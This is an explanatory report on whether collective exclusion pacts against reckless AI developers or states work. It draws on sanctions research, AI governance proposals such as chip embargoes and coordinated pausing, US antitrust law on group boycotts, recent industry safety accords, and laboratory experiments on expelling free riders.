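# Do collective exclusion pacts against reckless AI developers or states work?

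## What an exclusion pact is and what it would mean for one to work

An exclusion pact is an agreement among several parties to refuse some or all dealings with another party, the target, until the target meets a stated condition. Trade embargoes, investor boycotts and agreements among political parties not to govern with an extremist rival can take this form. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro trace the practice from medieval Iceland and medieval church law to the World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union. They use "outcasting" to mean enforcing rules without violence, by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership.

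Frontier developers are the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. In September 2026 the heads of several of them, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a slowdown, or any other burdensome precaution, is hard to keep up while a competitor ignores it. Some proposals would therefore have cautious developers or states exclude the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, would have a coalition of states withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside it. Such a pact targets reckless developers or states, meaning those that reject safety commitments the pact's members have accepted. The members apply that label, and the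 target may dispute it.

### What counts as a pact

An exclusion pact requires an agreement, so a single firm's refusal to deal with another doesn't count as one. The FTC, the US federal competition agency, tells businesses that any company can decide by itself to stop dealing with another, but that an agreement among competitors to do so may be an illegal boycott. In a 1924 case about groceries, the US Supreme Court held that a wholesaler could threaten to stop buying from a supplier that also sold to a rival, but said that an agreement among wholesalers to do this together would have been a different case. The distinction also matters in practice, because a target that loses one supplier can go to the next unless that supplier has promised to refuse as well.

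Unlike a pact, a legal ban works through punishment. A government that forbids a company to train a certain model can fine the company or seize its machines. The members of a pact stop supplying something, which Hathaway and Shapiro note usually takes no force because the target doesn't have to cooperate. A cloud company, for example, can close an account whether or not the customer agrees. Exclusion is weaker when the benefit being withheld is permission to act. In Hathaway and Shapiro's example, a port forbids a substandard oil tanker to sail, and if the crew ignores the order, somebody has to detain the ship. Stopping a developer that already owns its data center would also take force, because suppliers can refuse it new chips but cannot switch off the ones it has.

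Pacts and bans can also combine. When states agree to keep chips from a third country, their agreement is a pact, and each state then uses ordinary law, with penalties, to ban its own chipmakers from supplying that country.

Statements of disapproval and joint pledges are not exclusion pacts because they withhold nothing from a reckless developer. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). That November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, which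 promises shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks effective enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer that ignored either document might lose some goodwill but would keep its chips, investors and customers.

### What the members can withhold

Members of an exclusion pact can withhold only what they supply. An AI developer or an AI-building state needs compute, money, talent, knowledge and customers, and a pact could try to restrict access to any of these.

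Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven", where developers could escape other countries' rules. The few states that control the supply of advanced chips could block all shipments of them to that country.

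In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to delay its sale of shares to the public, citing safety and security, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). This is the nearest recent example to a financial exclusion pact, but the request came from only one investor. It would have become a pact if many funds had agreed to buy no shares until Anthropic met some condition. A great many would have had to join, because observers expected the sale to value the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ellmen (2026). Ellmen's article, *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*, describes responsible investors arguing over whether to hold AI companies at all, and which ones. The label "reckless" can also be disputed. The article reports that in 2024 three American philanthropies paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares because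 they thought the company's mission matched their own.

Talent and knowledge include researchers, joint work, and the techniques and model outputs a competitor can learn from. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese competitors engaged in "adversarial distillation", which means extracting a strong model's answers to improve another model. The companies complained about copying, not safety, but a safety pact could withhold model access in the same way.

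Finally, a pact can deny developers access to customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies form a coalition and allow into their markets only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. The paper recommends this over relying on chip controls because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model requires, so a chip embargo works only for a time. But closing a market puts no pressure on a developer that doesn't need to sell there, such as a military laboratory.

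How much exclusion hurts depends on how much the two sides dealt with each other beforehand. Economic sanctions give a rough idea of this, since governments have used them often enough to allow some counting. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and when do sanctions work?* that sanctions succeeded in about a third of the almost 200 cases in a widely used database, and in almost half of those where trade between the two sides had exceeded a tenth of the target's national income. Hathaway and Shapiro place Burma in 2011 at the other extreme, already so isolated that other states had little left to take away.

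The members of a pact can also depend on the party they are meant to exclude. When Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual-property obligations. As of 2011 Antigua had not done so, and Hathaway and Shapiro think one reason was that it bought 58% of its imports from the United States. Businesses that run on a frontier developer's models would face a similar problem if asked to shun it.

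### Success and failure on separate measures

A pact achieves *containment* if the target can do less of what the pact's members object to, whether or not it changes its mind. It achieves *compliance* if the target changes its conduct to end the exclusion. It achieves *deterrence* if others avoid the conduct because they expect to be excluded for it. Research on sanctions makes similar distinctions. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023), a study of sanctions against organized crime, treats changing the cost-benefit calculations of people who haven't been sanctioned as a goal in its own right.

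This distinction affects measured success rates. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite a study of United Nations sanctions that judged each measure by its purpose. Sanctions meant to force a change of behavior worked 10% of the time, and sanctions meant to constrain the target or send a signal worked 27% of the time. Part of that gap is to be expected, since constraining a target doesn't require its consent. A pact can therefore look less successful than it is if its members talk about compliance but would settle for containment.

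Pacts can also backfire. *Radicalization* means that exclusion makes the target's positions or conduct more extreme. The *support effect* is the target's gain or loss of votes, customers, money or public sympathy because of the exclusion. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how support rises as people rally around a sanctioned government, especially when they approve of the behavior the sanctions are meant to stop. A government can also shift the losses onto its opponents and direct the gains to its supporters, as Iraq's did in the 1990s.

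*Defection* means that a member of the pact deals with the target after all, usually because refusing would lose it business. *Backfilling* means that an outsider supplies what the members withhold. Either may serve the target equally well, but the members have to respond to them differently. They can threaten to exclude a defector too, but they have to persuade an outsider to cooperate, because it has promised them nothing.

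A pact can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a fictional developer, Norvane, releases four models a year and lets no outside evaluator test them. Three cloud companies that supply 80% of its compute agree to cut it off until it accepts testing. None of them defects, but a foreign cloud company replaces half of the lost compute, which leaves Norvane with 60% of what it had. Norvane now releases two models a year, still untested. The pact has partly contained Norvane but has not made it comply. It has also deterred two smaller developers, which had planned to drop outside testing but kept it after seeing what happened.

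Meanwhile Norvane's founder tells the public that a cartel is trying to strangle a competitor, and subscriptions rise by a third. In the second year the company releases its previously private model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. If it did that because of the exclusion, the pact has radicalized it. Containment also has to be reassessed, because thousands of strangers can now run an untested model on machines that the three cloud companies don't control. Anyone who judges the pact only by Norvane's compute will call it a success, even though the company never accepted testing.

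### Why the evidence is hard to read

The "because" in several of these definitions is hard to establish for a real target, since nobody picks targets at random. Political parties shun the most extreme party and states sanction the most defiant government, so the target usually differs from its peers before anyone excludes it. This selection effect distorts estimates of what exclusion does. If Norvane was the developer most hostile to oversight before the exclusion, its hostility two years later is weak evidence of the exclusion's effect.

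Nooruddin (2002) tried to correct for this in the case of sanctions. He used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a state imposes sanctions and whether they succeed, and allows unmeasured factors to influence both. The unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed, so the success rate among actual sanctions understates how well they would work against an average target. But reckless developers are not average targets, so the lower, observed rate may be the right one to use when planning a pact against them.

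Threats also distort the evidence, because a target that would rather give in than bear an exclusion has good reason to give in beforehand, leaving no exclusion to count. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concludes that most successful coercion should end at the threat. The teaching site Game Theory 101 goes further, saying that the most effective sanctions are never imposed. In one possible example, the threat of sanctions reportedly helped persuade President Saleh of Yemen to step down in 2012, according to Biersteker and van Bergeijk.

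Suppose a pact threatens 100 developers and 60 of them comply at once. The members exclude the other 40, and 8 of those later comply. A researcher who studies only the exclusions would find a success rate of 20%, even though 68 of the 100 threatened developers changed their conduct.

Even 68 may overstate the pact's effect. If 30 of the 60 that gave in were about to adopt the safety measures anyway, for commercial reasons or because a law was coming, the pact changed the conduct of 38 at most. The third difficulty, which affects every case, is that nobody can observe what the target would have done without the pact. A developer under a chip embargo may fall behind because of the embargo or because its managers made poor decisions, and an excluded party may gain votes that it would have gained anyway.

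The same problem affects findings that look solid. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successes in changing a target's behavior come in the first year of sanctions, while about 60% of failures have lasted more than three years. Their explanation, that targets adjust over time, is plausible, but governments also tend to lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that haven't. Long-running sanctions would therefore include many failures even if no target ever adjusted. Experiments can avoid the problem by assigning exclusion at random. Outside the laboratory, the best substitute is usually to compare the target with a similar one that nobody excluded, or to study a sudden change in who excluded whom.

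### Questions for each case

Cases as different as a party boycott and a chip embargo become comparable if the same questions go to all of them.

1. **What did the members withhold?** The answer includes how far the target depended on it.
2. **Who withheld it?** The outsiders who could have supplied the same thing matter as much as the members.
3. **On what condition would they have resumed dealings?** Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with a narrow demand, such as holding an election or handing over suspects, than with a vague one such as improving human rights. If the members never stated a condition, compliance was not really on offer.
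4. **What did the target do?** Its conduct before the exclusion belongs here too, since radicalization is a change and not a level.
5. **What happened to its support?** Votes, customers, money and sympathy can move in different directions.
6. **Who broke ranks?** A target that expects somebody to do so has a reason to wait, and it can help the process along. In the 1990s Libya rallied the Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity against the United Nations sanctions on it.

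## What has been proposed for AI, and whether rival labs may lawfully do it

In the most developed proposals for exclusion over AI, states would do the excluding. Proposals for rival labs mostly concern limits the labs would accept themselves, such as pausing together, and don't specify what should happen to a lab that won't join. Antitrust law is part of the reason. Governments don't have to consider it when they agree to embargo a country, but American companies that agree to shut out a competitor risk a lawsuit whatever their motive.

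| Proposal | Who refuses whom | Trigger | What they withhold | Way back in | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies (2026) | Members refuse adversaries, or perhaps all outsiders | Staying outside | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Meeting the coalition's standards | Nobody named |
| Certification of states (2023) | Certified states refuse uncertified ones | Lack of a certificate | Import markets, AI hardware | Certification | A new international organization |
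| Superintelligence treaty (2025) | Members refuse non-members | Staying outside | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Joining and accepting limits on training | The coalition, by tracking chips |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Nobody; the labs restrain themselves | A failed safety test | Their own further work | Reaching safety thresholds | The labs, or an auditor they share |
| Cloud customer checks (2023) | Cloud companies refuse risky customers | Heavy use of compute by a high-risk customer | Cloud computing | Satisfying the government's rules | Cloud companies, reporting to government |

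### States that would shut out other states

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the plan for a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants its members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and to align their safety rules. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". At home, he wants outside testers to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Governments would have the power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

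Besides safety, those standards would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so an authoritarian government that accepted every safety test would still be excluded. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctioned governments comply more readily with narrow demands, which suggests that few authoritarian governments would change enough to join. If some countries won't join, Amodei says the coalition should "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay repressive.

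Amodei does not say who would decide whether a candidate qualifies for the coalition. He also writes in one place of denying the AI supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another of denying it to adversaries. Only the first version would stop a neutral country from buying chips.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a new International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, by checking whether each state's own oversight of AI meets international standards. Certified states would ban imports from uncertified ones if AI had played a part anywhere in the supply chain, and could also stop exporting specialized hardware to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certification,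 which gives each member a selfish reason to enforce the bans. The import ban is a much bigger threat now than it was in 2023, because so many businesses use AI that the ban would come close to a general trade embargo, which would hurt the members too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would put the United States and China at the head of the coalition. Members would cap the computation used to train a model, and would verify the cap by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. Amodei's coalition would most likely exclude China, which makes its own AI chips and could backfill by supplying them to other states that the coalition had cut off.

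By the autumn Amodei was also asking for talks with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes a plan for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to ABC News, the easiest agreement Amodei has in mind with rival governments would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. China would get no chips in return for any of these agreements. The embargo is therefore a tool of containment that China cannot end by accepting safety commitments, so it has one less reason to accept them.

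### Labs that would pause together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing in 2023. Under their scheme, as Felstead describes it in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. In a stricter version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses. In a still stricter one, the labs sign a formal agreement with each other.

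Coordinated pausing withholds nothing from outsiders, so it isn't an exclusion pact, but it could easily create a demand for one. In an essay Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. An exclusion pact is one way to give labs that confidence, because a lab that kept training would have something to lose.

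Amodei now calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace instead. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, prompted by the prospect of AI systems that develop their own successors. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each lab. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would bind every American developer, so there would be no domestic holdout to exclude.

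Amodei also describes a kind of pressure that needs no agreement. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Each recruit is individually refusing to deal with a company, which can only influence companies that want to hire that recruit. The evidence that this works is Amodei's own account, and he benefits from it as Anthropic's chief executive.

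Milder forms of cooperation can also turn into exclusion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. None of these punishes anyone, but if the shared computing or warnings became valuable enough, a lab without them would fall behind, and the members would have to decide whom to admit.

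OpenAI's charter includes something like the reverse of an exclusion pact. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Other developers would then be competing against two leading developers working together. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter defines neither "safety-conscious" nor "close", so it is unclear when the promise would apply.

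### Cloud companies and investors

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme modelled on the rule that banks must check who their customers are. The US government would set a threshold of computing power and require cloud companies to identify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme depends on the government, which would write the rules and could make every American provider apply them, because otherwise a careful provider would lose customers to a careless one.

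Conditional finance is less developed. A pact among investors would need an agreed test of which developers count as reckless. The safety audits that the largest American developers have promised might one day provide one.

### What the companies have signed

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of these duties concerns developers that haven't signed.

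In December the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. For the board committees, the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "aim to" hold a meeting by January 31.

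These audits could still be useful to a later pact, since a failed audit would be a fairly clear trigger. Cloud companies or investors could agree to drop any developer that hadn't fixed serious problems its auditor had found. But they would have to see the audit report, which under the Accord goes to the developer's own board. The signers also don't control everything a developer needs. The six include Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Google, which rents out computing, but not Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses.

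Microsoft did sign the Paris Call, but the Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms again concerns only the signers' own systems.

### When US law forbids a joint refusal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means that once somebody proves such an agreement exists, its members can't defend it by showing that it did good.

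Lawyers call a joint refusal to deal a group boycott, and for decades the Supreme Court treated boycotts harshly. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The guild had its own inspectors and tribunal. It argued that copying was itself wrong, but the Court held that this would not excuse the boycott and called the guild in effect an "extra-governmental agency". In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop complained that a large competitor had got manufacturers and distributors to stop supplying it. The Court held that such a boycott was illegal even if the victim was so small that its loss made little difference to the economy.

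*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) comes closer to an AI safety pact. A gas industry association tested burners for safety and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners twice failed to get the seal. It alleged that its competitors took part in the testing and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court held that such a refusal, if proved, would be illegal per se. An association of AI developers that tested models, and whose members refused compute to anyone whose model failed, would look much the same to a judge.

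The Court has since narrowed the rule. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, which could still buy stock elsewhere but on worse terms. The Court held that expulsion was illegal per se only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. Otherwise, a court had to weigh the effects under the rule of reason. A year later, in a case about Indiana dentists who jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, the Court limited per se illegality mainly to powerful firms that cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) added that the agreement had to include direct competitors, so the rule of reason applies when one buyer and one supplier agree to drop another supplier.

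Two kinds of joint action are much safer legally. One is a boycott that makes political demands of people the boycotters don't compete with. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court held that the Constitution protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. The other is lobbying for a law, which companies may do together even if the law would hurt their competitors, under a 1961 decision about railroads that had campaigned against truckers.

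### What this means for the labs

The pact most likely to be illegal per se is one in which several frontier developers agree to cut a reckless rival off from chips or cloud computing, or press their suppliers to do it. The members compete with the target and together have market power, and the target cannot do without compute. An agreement among cloud companies might be safer because the target is their customer, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, so the target's lawyers would argue that they were protecting their own products. Pension funds with no AI business to protect would find an agreement easier to defend, although climate alliances among investors have come under legal pressure too. A cloud company that decides on its own to drop a customer breaks no rule against boycotts, as the 1924 grocery case shows.

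Felstead examines a different offense, agreeing to limit output. An agreement to pause is an agreement to produce less, and courts ordinarily condemn output limits among competitors per se, as they do price-fixing. If each lab decides on its own whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Felstead thinks the version with a shared auditor is more defensible, although one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work.

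Felstead also observes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but also prove an illegal agreement. If the consequence is that the other labs and their suppliers stop dealing with the defector, the agreement contains a boycott as well as an output limit, and a court could find it illegal on either ground.

Precedent suggests that the labs would struggle to defend themselves by pointing to the danger, even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Indiana dentists lost with a similar argument about the quality of care. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic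 and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A judge might accept that, but labs relying on it would risk triple damages, class actions by customers, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves.

Federal approval would also have to take the right form. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of federal officials gave oil companies no antitrust immunity. The White House Accord has more than tacit approval, but it is still voluntary. If the signers used their regular meetings to agree on a boycott, the president's signature probably wouldn't protect them.

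Felstead suggested several ways to give the labs more certainty:

- Congress could amend the law on joint research ventures, which currently leaves out agreements to restrict output, so that it covers narrow, time-limited restrictions tied to a specific danger.
- It could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines on collaboration, to replace those they withdrew in December 2024.
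- A group of labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

These would help a pause or a joint testing program more than a boycott. A law modeled on the 2015 act, for example, would let labs warn each other about a reckless developer but not agree to refuse to deal with it. Felstead thinks the surest fix is a statute that requires developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead also thinks this fix is the least likely to come soon.

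### The objection that safety pacts protect incumbents

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have sought more than guidelines, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Felstead had hoped for sympathy from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, who voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption.

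The suspicion crosses party lines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture these regulations because the companies originated them. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

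The objection is partly about cost. If embedded evaluators and outside audits cost a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. An exclusion pact makes this worse, because a small company that can't afford the program also loses its suppliers. The objection is also about control, because whoever writes the standard decides who counts as reckless. Established labs could write one that fits their own products, much as Radiant Burners accused its competitors of doing. They could even do this in good faith, since people who believe their own methods are the safe ones will tend to write those methods into the rules.

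The labs reply that their proposals spare small companies. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had supported. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal testing that Amodei proposes would also apply only above a threshold of computing power. Government agencies, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects, would do the testing, with safeguards against favoritism. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, which is evidence against the idea that the labs talk about safety only to get one.

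Thresholds address the complaint about cost, at least for start-ups. They give less protection to a company that has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders, because it crosses the threshold and must pass a test that its rivals may have helped write. Outside testers are a better protection if the labs don't choose them, but under the White House Accord each company hires its own.

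## Expulsion experiments and medieval trade embargoes: when a refusal holds

A lawful pact can still collapse, because a member may earn more by dealing with the target than by refusing. Economists study this temptation with laboratory games in which players can expel each other. Medieval merchants faced it whenever they tried to embargo a town that had robbed one of them.

### Voting out free riders

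The usual laboratory version is the *public goods game*. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter adds to the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their money and taking a share of what the others put in. A player who does that is a free rider, much like a developer that skips costly safety work while its competitors pay for theirs.

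In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had 128 Brown University students play a public goods game in groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds, and every dollar put into the pool paid 20 cents to each member. If all 16 gave everything, each would earn $32 a round instead of $10, but a lone free rider among 15 full contributors would earn $40. Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the players' money in the first round to 8% in the last.

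In other games, players saw what each member had given and could vote to expel people after every round but the last. An expulsion needed the votes of half the remaining members, and everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a fee worth about one US cent. Expelled players spent the rest of the game in a second group, where they received only $5 a round. In groups that had already played without expulsion, contributions under this rule started at 83% and reached almost 98% by round 12. Other groups played two games with the expulsion rule, and in the second, every remaining member gave the maximum for four rounds in a row.

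The groups that had first played without expulsion voted out 4.5 players on average. Those that played with the rule twice voted out 2.25 in the first game and 1.25 in the second. Most of the improvement came from deterrence. Contributions were higher from the first round, before anyone had voted, and players who received a few votes tended to give more in the next round. Average earnings also rose, even counting the expelled players.

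The expelled players did not reform. In the round when the others voted them out, most were still contributing something, about $6 on average, but in the second group most soon gave nothing. Bitterness isn't needed to explain this, because the second group never had enough members for contributing to pay, and the pact's members had given them no way to get back into the first group by behaving well.

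Contributions also dropped sharply in the last round, when nobody could be voted out any more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that players had contributed mainly out of fear of expulsion, and that this threat had kept them from learning to trust each other.

Expelling someone from a group of 16 costs the others little, so Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010), in *Ostracism and the provision of a public good*, tried groups of six. According to their 2005 working paper, 96 students in Bonn played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without. Each had 10 tokens a round, and each token put in the pool paid every member 0.6 tokens. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a full group. Expelled players made no more decisions but still received their 10 tokens a round. If a full group contributed everything, each member would have earned 36 tokens a round.

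After the first rounds, the remaining members contributed more than 80% of their tokens, or about 70% if expelled players are counted as giving nothing. The groups expelled 33 of the 96 players, about one in three, compared with one in six in the larger groups at Brown. Sixteen of the 33 were expelled in the first two rounds. Average earnings rose despite the smaller groups, but the difference was significant only at the 7% level when expelled players were included. Expelled players made no further decisions, so the experiment can't show whether exclusion would have made them more or less cooperative.

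Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, found that many groups chose an exclusion rule even when it cost them something, and that support for it grew over time. When Solda and Villeval let excluded players return, how well the players cooperated afterwards depended on how long the exclusion had lasted and on what they thought the others had intended by it.

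### Ostracism, aggression and extreme groups

Psychologists usually study the emotional effects of exclusion with Cyberball, an online game in which participants believe they are tossing a ball with two other people. The other players are a computer program, which stops passing the ball to some participants after a few throws. *The ordinal effects of ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants, found an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of exclusion by strangers.

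It is harder to predict how people will act after being excluded. In some experiments, excluded participants punished others with loud noise or hot sauce, while in others they went out of their way to be liked. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion*, a 2015 review, reports that excluded people behave well toward others when they see even a remote chance of being accepted. In one experiment it covers, they became more willing to make new friends through a student service. This is an argument for telling a target exactly how it can end its exclusion.

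The evidence that exclusion draws people to extreme groups is weaker. In one study in Hales (2014), *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups*, excluded participants were more willing to attend a meeting of an extreme group that had tried to recruit them. A replication in which participants had no personal contact with a recruiter found no difference. Hales suggests that exclusion makes people more open to an extreme group only if they have already met a member, but the replication could also have failed because the first result was a fluke.

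Later experiments found similar effects. Hales and Williams reported in 2018 that exclusion made participants more open to joining a gang. In a 2019 experiment by Pfundmair, people ignored on a video call were more willing to damage property for animal rights. All of these experiments measured what people said they would do shortly after a mild exclusion. A company cut off by its suppliers is in a very different position, and political parties that others refuse to govern with are a closer comparison. But if Hales and Williams are right about recruitment, an excluded developer is most likely to radicalize when someone less scrupulous offers to take it in, such as a government that wants a military laboratory.

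### When exclusion pays the people who do it

Punishment usually requires the punisher to give something up, so each member of a group would rather leave it to the others. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) shows that exclusion can avoid this problem if it leaves more for those who remain.

Suppose five people can each put $10 into a pool, which triples and is then split equally. Four of them contribute and the fifth doesn't. The pool grows to $120 and each person receives $24, which puts each contributor $14 ahead. If they shut out the free rider, they split the same $120 four ways and are each $20 ahead. Each contributor gains $6, so any one of them would be willing to do the excluding alone if it cost less than $6.

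Exclusion of this kind can even start with one person. A single contributor among four free riders turns $10 into $30 but gets back only $6 of it. If the contributor can exclude the other four, they keep the whole $30 and profit as long as each exclusion costs less than $5. A lone contributor who fined the free riders instead would still get back only $6 and would also have to pay for the fines.

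Sasaki and Uchida also consider members who contribute but never punish free riders. When the punishment is a fine, these members keep the resources that punishers spend on fining, and they gradually replace the punishers until free riders can take over. When the punishment is exclusion, an occasional free rider is enough to keep some excluders around, because groups without excluders lose part of their pool to the free rider. This stops working if watching for free riders takes a lot of resources, since members then gain by not watching. In the model of *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), cooperation also depends on excluding free riders early, before they have profited from many rounds.

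The two expulsion experiments offered no such direct gain. Every dollar or token contributed paid a fixed amount to each member, so removing a free rider left no more for the rest, and removing somebody who gave a little made them slightly poorer. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed their game so that purely selfish players who knew each other to be selfish would never vote to expel anyone. Players voted to expel others anyway, most likely because some were annoyed enough by free riders to pay a cent to be rid of them.

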